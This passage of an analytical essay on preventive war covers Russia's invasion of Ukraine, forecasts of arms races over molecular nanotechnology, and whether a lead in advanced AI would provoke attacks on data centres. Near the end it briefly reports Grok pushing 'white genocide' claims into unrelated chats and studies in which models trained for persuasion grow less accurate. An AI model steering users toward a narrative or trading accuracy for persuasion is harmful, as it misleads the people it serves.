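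Posen replies that Putin's motives were "plausibly, and, for me, probably preventive", and that the war, like most, had several causes. He quotes NATO's 2019 statement that it was the strongest alliance in history and remained open to new members. He finds it implausible that Russia could have watched such an alliance approach without concern. This shows that concern was reasonable, but it is much weaker evidence that the concern led to the invasion.

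Most case studies use the facts of a case to test a theory, but Posen openly treats the theory of preventive war as valid and uses it to interpret incomplete facts. The invasion therefore cannot count as new support for the theory. A scholar who infers that Putin feared a power shift partly because great powers usually do cannot then cite Putin as further evidence that they do. Posen's list of expectations provides some check, since the facts might have contradicted it. But a ruler bent on controlling Ukraine would also have protested against NATO, tried to keep it out of Ukraine and worried about running out of time.

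Other realists might not accept his starting point. In *Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Rhamey, Lanoszka and colleagues, 2025), Seva Gunitsky argues that Mearsheimer's own theory, offensive realism, does not support the claim that NATO cornered Russia. He describes Russia as a fallen power that recovered, helped by high energy prices, and began to assert itself against its neighbours. On that view, Russia attacked because it had grown stronger.

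The disagreement matters for ending the war. Posen thinks that if Russia's motives were largely military, a settlement would have to exclude Ukraine from NATO. Hughes warns that governments may underestimate Putin's determination if they overlook a real security motive, and may press Ukraine into needless concessions if they imagine one. On the present evidence, the wish to control Ukraine explains more of Russia's conduct than fear of NATO or of democracy. Both fears may have made losing that control seem more dangerous to Putin, and private records could still change how much weight each fear deserves.

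### What the wars did for the regimes that began them

The regime motive does not appear alone in any of these four wars. Austria-Hungary is the clearest case of its combining with a fear of declining military power. In France, the domestic struggle mattered more than any change in the military balance. Saddam worried about subversion but attacked an enemy that had become weaker, and in Russia's case both the regime motive and the military one remain in dispute. Four wars cannot show how often a regime motive contributes to war, especially since this section includes them because someone suspected such a motive.

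Short interventions against weak neighbours come closer to being wars fought only to protect a regime at home. In 1821 an Austrian army crushed a constitutional revolution in Naples, whose forces were no danger to Austria. The Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 largely because its leaders feared that liberal reforms there would spread, though they also wanted to keep the country in their alliance. Both interventions quickly restored a friendly government, at little risk to the rulers who ordered them.

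The larger wars went worse for the governments that started them. France's constitutional monarchy fell less than four months after it declared war, and Brissot was guillotined the following year. Austria-Hungary broke up in 1918. Saddam survived eight years of war with Iran, but from 1982 Iran demanded his removal as a condition of peace and sent its army into Iraq. This threatened him far more than Iran's broadcasts had. In 1990 he again accepted the river border that he had gone to war to change.

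Putin was still in power four years after he invaded Ukraine. The war gave him a reason to ban criticism of the army and close most of the remaining independent media, so it may have tightened his control. It also led to the most serious armed challenge to his rule, in June 2023, when the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent his troops from Ukraine towards Moscow.

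## Forecasts of war over molecular nanotechnology

Since the 1980s, a few engineers and physicists have warned of war over molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building products atom by atom with machines that could also copy themselves. Nobody has built this technology, but they expect it to shift military power far faster than railways or reactors did.

### Factories that copy themselves

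The American engineer Eric Drexler made the idea of molecular nanotechnology famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He described molecular machines called assemblers that would press small groups of atoms into exact positions, where they would bond. In *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, the German physicist Altmann (2005) compares this to the way living cells follow instructions in DNA to join amino acids into proteins. With the right program, an assembler could build another, and the number of assemblers would double with each round of copying.

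Suppose a machine contains a billion carbon atoms and copies itself every 15 minutes, as does each copy. With enough material and energy, its descendants would weigh more than a tonne after sixteen and a half hours, and more than a million tonnes five hours later. If each copy took half a day, the first tonne would take about a month. The machines could then stop copying themselves and make weapons.

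Forecasts that arsenals could multiply within weeks or even days are based on such calculations. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, assumed a copying time of about 15 minutes and concluded that an advanced system could turn all the material available to it into finished products in as little as a day. Early systems would be slower and might need vats of fluid and special raw materials.

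Some American officers took the idea seriously. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 1995 that military uses of molecular manufacturing had more potential than nuclear weapons to change the balance of power. *Small Security*, a 2002 paper by Petersen and Egan from the US National Defense University, repeated his warning and quoted Gubrud at length.

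### Gubrud's argument

Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote that no country was close to building assemblers. He expected a race to begin once they seemed about five years away. *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter from the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, describes how such a race might start. In this scenario, Japan takes the lead because it wants to stop depending on foreign food and raw materials, Europe looks on with hostility, and secret military programmes follow.

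Gubrud doubted that anyone would win such a race decisively. Finishing even a few years early would be very expensive, so countries that could not afford a crash programme might still be close behind. The leader would have at most a few years to stop rivals from emerging. He thought its politicians would probably not dare to attack a large nuclear power, and that a democracy would recoil from attacking any large country without provocation. He therefore expected several states to acquire the technology at about the same time.

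He considered this more dangerous than a large gap between states. A much weaker country may give way when threatened, but threats between equals tend to make both more hostile. Rapid copying would also make equality easy to lose, because a state would fall behind by a factor of two for each round of copying it missed. If copying took 15 minutes, a state that started an hour late would face sixteen times as many weapons as it had.

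That advantage would not last. If both states had the same resources, the late starter would catch up an hour after the leader ran out of materials. The leader would briefly be far stronger but, like the declining state in Fearon's model, would know it was about to lose its lead. Gubrud thought it might feel compelled to attack before that happened. A state with fewer resources would have a particular reason to start early and in secret, since it would be weaker once both had finished. An established power that saw a newcomer growing quickly might also attack. Gubrud calls these attacks preemptive, although their motive is preventive.

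A state that could multiply its forces in a day would need to hide the build-up only for that day, whereas Iraq had to hide its uranium programme for years. Inspectors who found the weapons a week later would be too late to prevent the shift in power.

Fear of nuclear retaliation would normally discourage an attack on a nuclear power, but Gubrud argued that molecular manufacturing could weaken that fear. Machines could dig deep shelters for a whole population, perhaps within days, and produce interceptors in almost any number. Tiny sensors spread through the oceans could find missile submarines. Devices the size of insects could enter a rival's bases and disable its weapons. A government that discovered them might not know whether they were being used for spying or were about to disable its weapons.

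Gubrud thought nuclear weapons might remain useful. He expected that a large nuclear power without assemblers could build tens of thousands of warheads in about a decade, and a state with assemblers might build millions. Early nanomachines might also be especially sensitive to radiation. But untested and secret weapons on both sides would make governments less confident in their second-strike capability. If a government also doubted its rival's ability to retaliate, it would expect less damage from a war and be more tempted to attack.

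A build-up would also bring opposing forces into close contact in the oceans and in orbit, where no border separates them. If rival devices were ten metres apart and fired projectiles at one kilometre per second, a simultaneous attack would hit its targets in a hundredth of a second. A warning travelling at the speed of light would take more than three times as long to cross 10,000 kilometres of ocean. The more devices each side built, the closer together they would be and the greater the advantage of striking first. On land the warning time would also be short, but it would not keep shrinking, because the two sides would meet only along their borders.

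Gubrud thinks the danger is greatest when molecular nanotechnology first appears, but a military build-up in a single day would require an advanced version of it. Early factories that needed special vats and raw materials would be slower, and a rival might be able to find and bomb them. The danger at that stage would come more from secrecy and fear of the next breakthrough than from factories copying themselves in minutes.

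He compares the transition to the years between the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American plans relied on a massive first strike if a major war seemed inevitable. That period supports his view that new weapons create pressure to strike first. But the United States and the Soviet Union did not go to war, and they had years to adjust to each new weapon.

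Drexler later gave a reason to expect less conflict. Gubrud had predicted disputes over resources that the new machines would make usable, especially in space and under the sea. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes Drexler's reply to this kind of worry, which was that countries would have no vital interest in resources that were no longer scarce or in export markets they no longer needed. Abundance might remove a motive for conquest, but it would not reassure a government that feared its rival's weapons. Gubrud also expected the decline of trade to remove an important shared interest in peace.

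### Rulers who no longer need their people

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argued that states had always needed people because their power rested on human labour. If assemblers and AI did the work, a government could oppress or even kill its population without weakening itself.

A ruler in that position would have less to fear from a labor strike or a mutiny, and so less reason to fight a war to save his regime. But he could start a war without taxpayers' consent or soldiers' obedience. Drexler's argument therefore does not show whether such rulers would fight more often.

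Gubrud was more concerned about the upheaval before any new order took hold. He expected local production to replace much of world trade and machines to replace paid work, leaving city populations with little hope of improving their lives. Frightened voters might turn to demagogues, and disorder could bring "intemperate leadership" to power when governments had very little time to make military decisions. *Stopping the Nanotech Arms Race* (2007) quotes a similar warning from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which studied the risks of molecular manufacturing, that nations attack "to satisfy internal political pressures". *Small Machines, Big Choices*, by Treder and Phoenix, lists oppressive worldwide government and a fast arms race leading to global war among the possible dangers.

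However, Chiozza and Goemans found that political insecurity does not reliably produce aggression. Most of these forecasts also concern trouble that begins at home, not a rival's threat to the regime. Gubrud comes closest to describing such a threat when he predicts that countries without the technology would become more vulnerable to "sophisticated forms of control or subversion" by those that have it. Their rulers would have a reason to attack before falling too far behind, but little chance of winning after that.

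### The military nanotechnology that exists

Nanotechnology also more broadly means any engineering of structures smaller than about 100 nanometres, a thousandth of the width of a thick human hair. Altmann studied what armed forces were doing with it. The United States had begun its national programme in 2000, partly because it thought it was behind Europe and Japan. A quarter to a third of federal spending on nanotechnology went to military research. Altmann classed 36 of the 313 programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, as nanotechnology in a narrow sense.

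The likely applications were sensors, lighter materials, faster computers and small robots, most of them ten or more years away. Altmann expected no marked change in nuclear weapons, whereas Gubrud feared that deterrence could weaken. But Altmann thought armed autonomous machines could make military confrontations less stable, and that all the applications could encourage arms races.

Altmann set molecular manufacturing aside as more speculative, but thought it deserved serious attention because it did not obviously break any law of nature. The chemist Richard Smalley had dismissed self-copying mechanical nanobots in 2001 as "simply not possible in our world". He argued that a machine's fingers would be too thick to handle single atoms and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler and his colleagues disputed this, and Altmann knew of no paper in a refereed journal that criticised the basic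 concept.

Nine years later, Kosal (2014) found in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* that the predicted new class of weapons "remains to be realized". Industry was making nanomaterials by the tonne, but for products such as coatings, electronics and sunscreens. She called the earlier talk of self-copying assemblers "hyperbole" and noted that even Drexler had distanced himself from the idea of self-replicating "nano-bots".

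These studies show that governments can compete in nanotechnology for years without the runaway build-up Gubrud feared, because their research produced better components for existing forces but no new way to multiply those forces. The studies don't test whether assemblers would cause a war.

### Molecular manufacturing in 2026

The closest work to Drexler's original proposal comes from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company partly funded by the Canadian government. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image and move single atoms, to build carbon structures on silicon at 4 kelvin (about −269 °C). They brought the silicon up to a molecule carrying two carbon atoms, let a bond form, then pulled the silicon away with the carbon attached.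 Using a new molecule each time, they placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X.

They also built an eight-atom pattern in four steps. Each step succeeded between 84 and 97 per cent of the time, so if the steps are independent, the whole pattern should succeed about 70 per cent of the time. Even at 97 per cent per step, a run of 100 steps would succeed only about one time in twenty. At two atoms per step, the billion-atom machine in the earlier example would need 500 million steps.

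In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), Blue, Morin and colleagues from the same company used a similar tool on bare silicon. The tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and they could target no more than about five steps in a row. A redesigned tool for removing silicon worked in all 163 attempts, and they used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence. They could also remove some stray atoms, which they describe as a preliminary form of error correction.

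These results weaken Smalley's objection, because a molecular tool can release atoms where its operators want them. But each transfer uses up a tool, and the microscope cannot build a copy of itself.

Other approaches are also far from a self-copying factory:

- Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States have trained an AI system to build materials by moving individual molecules, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). It needed more than 25 hours to make one structure, as Adrien (2026), in *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule*, reports.
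- DNA origami folds strands of DNA into chosen shapes. Dam (2026), in *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics*, lists stability and large-scale manufacturing among its remaining problems.
- The company Atomic Machines has raised $250 million for a system that builds tiny machines from code, according to Popa (2026), in *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a 50-microsecond switch*. Despite the company's name, these are micro-machines, which are much larger than molecules.

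Treder and Phoenix consider the time needed to develop molecular manufacturing a major unknown. AI-driven research could shorten that time, but as of 2026 no state has an assembler programme close enough to success to give a rival a reason to attack.

### Which steps need molecular machines

Much of Gubrud's argument does not depend on placing atoms precisely.

| Step in the argument | What it requires | Would it hold for another fast, concealable means of production? |
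|---|---|---|
| A short delay leaves a state badly outnumbered | Weapons production that doubles before a rival can respond | Yes |
| The leader attacks before it loses its advantage | A temporary lead large enough to win a war | Yes |
| Leaders doubt that nuclear retaliation would work | Shelters, interceptors, or ways to find and disable nuclear weapons | Only if it could supply these |
| Forces in close contact gain by striking first | Many weapons mixed together at sea or in space | Partly, though larger weapons would be farther apart |
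| Upheaval at home brings reckless leaders to power | Machines that replace most paid work | Only if it did the same |

The leader's advantage depends on how fast its arsenal grows and how quickly the rival can react. If a rival needs a month to notice a build-up and start its own, an arsenal that doubles every week will give the leader an advantage of about twenty to one. If the arsenal takes a year to double, the same delay gives an advantage of only 6 per cent. Gubrud argued that military production run entirely by AI could lead to much the same dilemmas without molecular machines, though it would probably copy itself more slowly.

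Fast production alone would not make it safe to attack a nuclear power. A state with twenty times as many drones as its rival would still risk losing its cities unless it could find, disable or intercept nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons.

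## Whether a lead in advanced AI would provoke an attack

Some writers expect advanced AI to do far more than multiply drones. They mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which would be far better than people at nearly all of them. Such systems could do scientific research, so the first country to have them might improve all its weapons at once and find a way to disarm its nuclear rivals. It would then hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states and to stay ahead of them.

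Another government might decide to attack before that happened. The case for doing so needs five premises:

1. A lead in advanced AI turns into a large and lasting military lead.
2. Other governments come to believe this in time to act.
3. They can see which country is about to take the lead.
4. An attack would stop that country, or delay it for long enough to matter.
5. The retaliation they expect is bearable.

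Burdette and Demelash (2025) analyse three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, and conclude that the probability of war is low. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, quotes the four variables they use: the character of the expected power shift, how well different kinds of preventive action would work, the costs of those actions, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The last variable resembles one of Levy's four considerations but is missing from the five premises. A government that expects its rival to fight it or make excessive demands has more reason to attack than one that only expects to become weaker.

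### How a lead of months could become decisive

The first premise goes back at least to 2011, when Shulman and Armstrong compared a race for advanced AI with the race for the atomic bomb. They were concerned about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems and research of every kind speeds up enormously. A rival only a few months behind might then be many generations of technology behind. They thought a gap of this size was much more likely than a one-generation lead to let the leader disarm its nuclear rivals safely. They did not think better drones would upset the balance between the leading powers, because a state slightly behind could still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

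A six-month lead in AI may be overwhelming or almost worthless, depending on how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a rival's intelligence explosion begins six months after the leader's. If research runs at 100 times the ordinary pace during those months, the leader will make 50 years of ordinary progress while the rival makes half a year's. At ten times the ordinary pace, the leader will make five years of progress, and at twice the pace, one year.

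New weapons also need experiments, prototypes and factories, which AI may not be able to speed up as much. If half the work of producing a weapon could not be sped up, making the other half 100 times faster would about double the overall pace. In its six months, the leader would then make about one year of progress instead of 50. If only a tenth of the work could not be sped up, it would make between four and five years of progress.

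James Fearon, whose model of preventive war appears earlier, makes a similar objection in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). An AI system might produce a brilliant design for a drone swarm, but somebody would still have to build the factories. An army would then have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones, and the people making those decisions would have conflicting interests. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, also argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would have to find valuable tasks for it and carry them out more cheaply than by other means, which might not always be feasible.

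Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the first premise for the sake of argument, to show what follows for people who believe it. They write that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it met two conditions. It would have to improve military power very fast, since rivals could keep up with gradual improvement through their own projects, and it would have to undermine nuclear deterrence.

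The lead would also have to last. Shulman and Armstrong note that the first five nuclear powers first tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and that spies inside the American project helped the Soviet Union come second. AI may be easier to steal than the bomb was. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who contributed to the same collection as Fearon, cites RAND experts who found that the leading AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out the most capable state hackers. He expects other states to stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by how much computing power they have to run the systems they steal.

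The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best American models are months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Under Shulman and Armstrong's assumptions, a lead of that size could be enough for dominance, but if research speeds up only modestly, China could catch up before the lead affected the military balance. According to Import AI, Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect these changes to happen quickly and the first country's advantage to last.

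### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that nuclear deterrence was central to preventing total war between the United States and the Soviet Union, because an attacker could expect to be destroyed in return. Fearon argues that AI could overturn this deterrence only by letting a state destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used, or block nearly every weapon the rival launched.

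A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. If the rival had 200 warheads and the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest, its chance of destroying all 200 would be only 13 per cent. Even with a 99.9 per cent chance for each warhead, there would be an 18 per cent chance that at least one survived.

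This calculation would not apply if a single cyberattack could disable the whole arsenal. Fearon answers that governments can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks more thoroughly than they do now. Disabling communications would also help the attacker only temporarily, so it would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, considers an attack in which miniature drones set off small explosions to block missile launchers. He thinks the drones would probably miss some launchers, potentially leaving dozens of warheads for retaliation.

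A defence against nuclear attack would face similar problems. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys can give the defender many more objects to track. A rival that no longer trusted its missiles to get through could smuggle small nuclear devices into the defender's country, much as criminals smuggle drugs, or send them into its ports in undersea vehicles. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

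Fearon expects governments to respond to improvements in AI with countermeasures like these. Some, such as submarines, already exist, but others would take years to build, and in that time the leader in Shulman and Armstrong's scenario might advance by several generations of technology. Fearon declines to consider advances that large. He argues that if we may credit AI with any power the laws of physics allow, we can't discuss policy, because no response would be adequate. This is a fair complaint about the debate, but it doesn't show that a lead of several generations would be harmless. He makes a strong case that AI will not quickly make nuclear weapons useless, but a weaker one about what might be possible after a long intelligence explosion.

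If he is right, the main reason for a preventive attack disappears, at least for a country with well-protected nuclear forces. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that if a country could still deter the leading state after superintelligence existed, superintelligence would not have given the leading state a decisive advantage. A lesser advantage could still alarm rivals. Fearon accepts that AI might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan, or help a state seize territory from a country without nuclear weapons. He also accepts that leaders in a crisis might be more tempted to strike first if AI seemed to have weakened the other side's deterrent.

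### What governments believe and what they can see

A government can attack to stop a rival from building a superweapon even if the weapon would never have worked. Karl Mueller, who also contributed to the RAND and Perry World House collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than when AGI arrives or what it actually does. Brundage similarly warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent.

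The belief that a lead in AI would be decisive now seems stronger in Washington than in Beijing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American policymakers came to think, after the release of ChatGPT, that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to get it would permanently dominate the others. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government, but that it is not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley and may never be. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), experts at a meeting on AGI cautioned against describing the competition as a symmetrical race, because China puts more emphasis on spreading AI through its existing industries.

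Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than influential Americans to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A government that shares this doubt has no reason to attack over AI, but it might change its mind. Delaney expects China's awareness to grow greatly as AI affects the world more. Americans may also help persuade it through their public statements. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who urged democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and they argue that such statements give China and Russia clear reason to worry.

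Governments may also disagree about how much time they have. In a collection of papers published in September 2025, Brundage expected computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thought armies and economies would then need more than a few years to absorb it. Sarah Kreps assumed AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Progress in 2026 has been closer to what Brundage expected than to what Kreps assumed, but a government still cannot tell from any of these forecasts when it would have to act.

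How fast AI improves affects both whether a lead would be decisive and whether a rival could anticipate it. If an intelligence explosion took a few weeks, other governments might not notice until it was too late to attack. If it took many years, they could probably build similar systems and would have no reason to attack. Delaney thinks an explosion that took between months and years would give rivals time to become alarmed and act.

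Katzke and Futerman doubt that a government could keep a superintelligence project secret, because the project would need so much computing power. But an outsider who can count data centres may not know what is running inside them. Kreps points out that progress in AI lies largely in data, private code and computing clusters, which are much harder to observe than missiles. She considers the resulting long period of uncertainty the most dangerous part of the race. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a rival that cannot be sure of detecting a programme sometimes attacks on suspicion. With AI, suspicion could fall on almost any large data centre, because the machines used for AI can also serve banks and film studios.

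There is also no obvious point at which a government should act. A nuclear test is a single event, but a company can add computing power and automate its research a little at a time. Delaney notes that the United States could therefore advance without ever giving China a clear reason to intervene. He also offers the reply that a country can be deterred by a limit without knowing exactly where it is. Russian pilots do not know what would make a NATO country shoot them down, but they would probably be bolder if they knew that nothing would.

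### Data centres as targets

An attacker would have many possible targets. Mueller lists laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the AI models themselves, and the researchers and investors behind them. Delaney ranks the possible methods by severity. The mildest are cyberattacks and covert sabotage, such as hiring local criminals to cut cables, followed by assassinations and missile strikes. The most severe are nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would damage electronics across much of a continent. He thinks China is far less likely to use the more severe methods.

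AI is in some ways an easier target than Iran's enrichment programme. Delaney observes that the necessary computing power is very centralised, and data centres are hard to hide and need a steady supply of electricity. An intruder might also plant malicious code in a model, or merely claim to have done so, which could make its owners unwilling to trust it with military work. But a determined government could move its computers underground or train models across many sites, and bombing a data centre would not destroy engineers' knowledge or copies of a model kept elsewhere.

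The value of delaying a rival depends on the size of its lead. Suppose a country is eight months behind and its attack sets the leader back six months. The leader is still two months ahead and is now an enemy. If the attack instead sets the leader back a year, the attacker moves four months ahead, and the former leader has the same reason to attack. If the former leader retaliates and also causes a year's delay, the original eight-month gap returns. A country that wanted to win the race would gain little from such an exchange, though one that wanted everybody to slow down might gain something.

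In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran reportedly bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. This is evidence that governments now regard data centres as military targets, but the war had begun a few days or weeks earlier for other reasons, so it does not show that governments would start a war over AI.

Mueller expects something similar if China and the United States ever fight over Taiwan. Either country might threaten or attack the other's AI industry to put pressure on its rival or to weaken its rival's economy and armed forces. Delaney also thinks that strikes on American data centres would seem less outlandish once the two countries were at war. The greatest obstacle to such an attack is the fear of starting a war, which would no longer apply.

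### The price of an attack

Katzke and Futerman recognise that a full nuclear war would be as bad for the attacker as a rival's superintelligence. But they argue that a government might still risk a limited attack with cyber weapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, because the victim would also want to avoid a full nuclear war. They call this a preemptive attack, though its motive would be preventive.

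A simple calculation shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose a government values a future under a dominant rival at 3, a future without one at 10 and nuclear war at zero, and thinks an attack would succeed half the time.

| What the government believes | Highest risk of nuclear war at which it would attack |
|---|---|
| The rival will certainly become dominant | 54% |
| The rival has a 30 per cent chance of becoming dominant | 12% |
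| The rival will certainly become dominant, but the government's own nuclear weapons will still protect it, so that this future is worth 8 instead of 3 | 11% |

A government that fully believes advanced AI would give a rival a decisive strategic advantage would accept a terrible risk to prevent it. The government would be far more cautious if it had moderate doubts about the technology or moderate confidence in its own nuclear weapons.

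Delaney doubts that China would attack, first because it would fear escalation. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with one another. AI also supports so much of a modern economy and army that the victim might see a raid on a few data centres as an attack on the whole country. China could reasonably expect fierce retaliation for missile strikes on American soil, particularly if the United States had promised it.

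These fears do less to deter an attack that the victim cannot trace. Mueller notes that a government can threaten to punish a missile strike, but that sabotage, assassination and hacking are much harder to deter if nobody can prove who was responsible. Some of these methods are also cheap, so a government may try them even if they will probably fail. The Stuxnet worm did real damage to Iran's nuclear programme but did not stop it.

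### How likely an attack is

Delaney puts numbers on his judgements, in order to test a proposal that states should deter one another's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. He assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the potential attacker:

- He gives a probability of about 70 per cent that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence.
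- If China did expect this, he thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months.
- If China did attack, he thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war.

Multiplying the three figures gives Delaney's estimate of the chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, holds the United States back, which is about 25 per cent. The same figures imply a 42 per cent chance of attacks that cause a serious delay, and a 17 per cent chance that China makes such attacks and the United States refuses to back down. The last outcome is the most likely to lead to a major war, though Delaney doesn't say how often it would.

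These figures are one analyst's guesses, and simply multiplying them does not fully account for how much they depend on one another. Delaney himself notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate. Lowering each of the first two figures by 20 percentage points would reduce the chance of a serious attack from 42 to 20 per cent.

Burdette and Demelash seem far more optimistic than Delaney mostly because they are estimating something different. They rate the probability of war as low, while Delaney's 42 per cent includes hacking and covert sabotage that might never lead to war. Both could be right if governments limited themselves to attacks they could deny. Past attacks on nuclear programmes make this plausible, since neither Stuxnet nor Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria started a war. But none of the countries attacked was a great power or could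 have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

Either estimate could be too low because of the last of Burdette and Demelash's variables, the belief that conflict is inevitable. If China expected the United States to use a decisive advantage to overthrow the Chinese government, Delaney thinks it would have reason to take extraordinary risks. The United States could promise restraint, but other countries would have little means of holding it to that promise once it was dominant, which is an extreme form of Fearon's commitment problem. Delaney also thinks China might have less to fear, because even a dominant United States might decide that crushing China was not worth the lost trade or the danger to American cities from any surviving Chinese nuclear weapons.

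### Laggards and leaders

The country that is behind seems to have the clearest motive to attack, because it faces lasting inferiority. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason to attack American AI than China does, since Russia cannot otherwise compete. Mueller thinks China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. China would then want spies in American laboratories, and bombing those laboratories would defeat the purpose. This plan could fail if China lacked the computing power to run what it stole, and China might then have a reason to attack after all.

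Burdette and Demelash think that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a revised version of their paper, extends this comparison from wars to preventive attacks in general. The theory of preventive war suggests why. A country that already had AGI would know what the technology could do, while a country without it would have to rely on forecasts. The leader would also be attacking a weaker opponent, perhaps with new weapons that made retaliation less likely. And if its rival was about to catch up, the leader would be the declining state, with a temporary chance to win.

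Shulman and Armstrong argue that the winner of an intelligence explosion could secure its monopoly with much less spending and loss of life than the United States would have faced in preserving its nuclear monopoly after 1945. The United States did not attack to keep that monopoly, but a leader in AI might find an attack easier.

But a leader also has less to lose by waiting, because if its rival catches up, the two return to roughly the equality they had before. Suppose that the leader values a monopoly at 10 and equality at 8, and that an attack would again succeed half the time. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the risk of nuclear war is below 11 per cent. A leader whose AI could reliably find and disable the rival's nuclear weapons might meet that condition. Otherwise, it would probably have to accept a second AGI power. The danger of an attack by either a leader or a laggard therefore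 depends heavily on whether AI can defeat a second-strike capability.

A government that is ahead could also fear falling behind. If it expected a rival to sabotage its AI industry, it might attack the rival's means of doing so. Mueller includes such attacks among the ways a state could protect its AI industry, but warns that they could trigger a major war between the United States and China.

### What CNAS proposed

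CNAS published its study on 27 August 2026. Jacob Stokes, who wrote it and worked on national security in the Obama administration, asks what the United States and China would have to decide in each of four situations: when both are pursuing AGI, when one is on the verge of it, when only one has it, and when both do. The executive summary warns that the race could increase the risk of military conflict, and makes nine recommendations to the American government, none of which is to attack data centres. One is to run a scenario exercise on the circumstances in which America might act to prevent a Chinese AGI, and how it might do so. Another is to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. A third is to set up diplomatic channels on AI with China as well as with allies.

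Press coverage emphasised a more dramatic part of Stokes's argument. He reportedly wrote that the government should consider using diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military force to prevent China from reaching AGI first, and that force might include striking data centres before China succeeded. He acknowledged that such strikes could lead to a general war. At an online event the following week, he reportedly said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify these measures.

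The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, describes all this only as a suggestion of military strikes. That blurs the difference between planning for an option and advising a government to use it. Governments routinely plan for wars they hope to avoid, though planning can make an option seem more normal and may alarm the country it concerns. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said that striking data centres because of how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness".

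Stokes worried that China, though currently behind, might overtake the United States through a surprise breakthrough, perhaps in robotics. American agencies would then have to decide from incomplete intelligence whether the breakthrough was real and whether it would matter in a war. Chinese officials who follow the American debate have a reason to hide or harden their data centres, which would make that intelligence worse.

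## Whether a rival's AI could threaten a government's control at home

China's leaders could trust their nuclear weapons to prevent an American attack and still worry about what American AI might do inside China. A rival might use AI to turn citizens against their leaders, help people get around censorship, disable the computers that police and officials rely on, or threaten the leaders personally. The best evidence concerns persuasion, because researchers can test it on volunteers.

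### Persuasion

In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball or sinus treatment. This behavior was easy to notice, but a company or government that controls a chatbot could also steer its users more subtly.

AI can change people's minds when they agree to discuss politics with it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Extra training made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Both increased persuasiveness more than using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the individual did, but also made the models' claims less accurate. *Artificial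 intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour as well as opinions.

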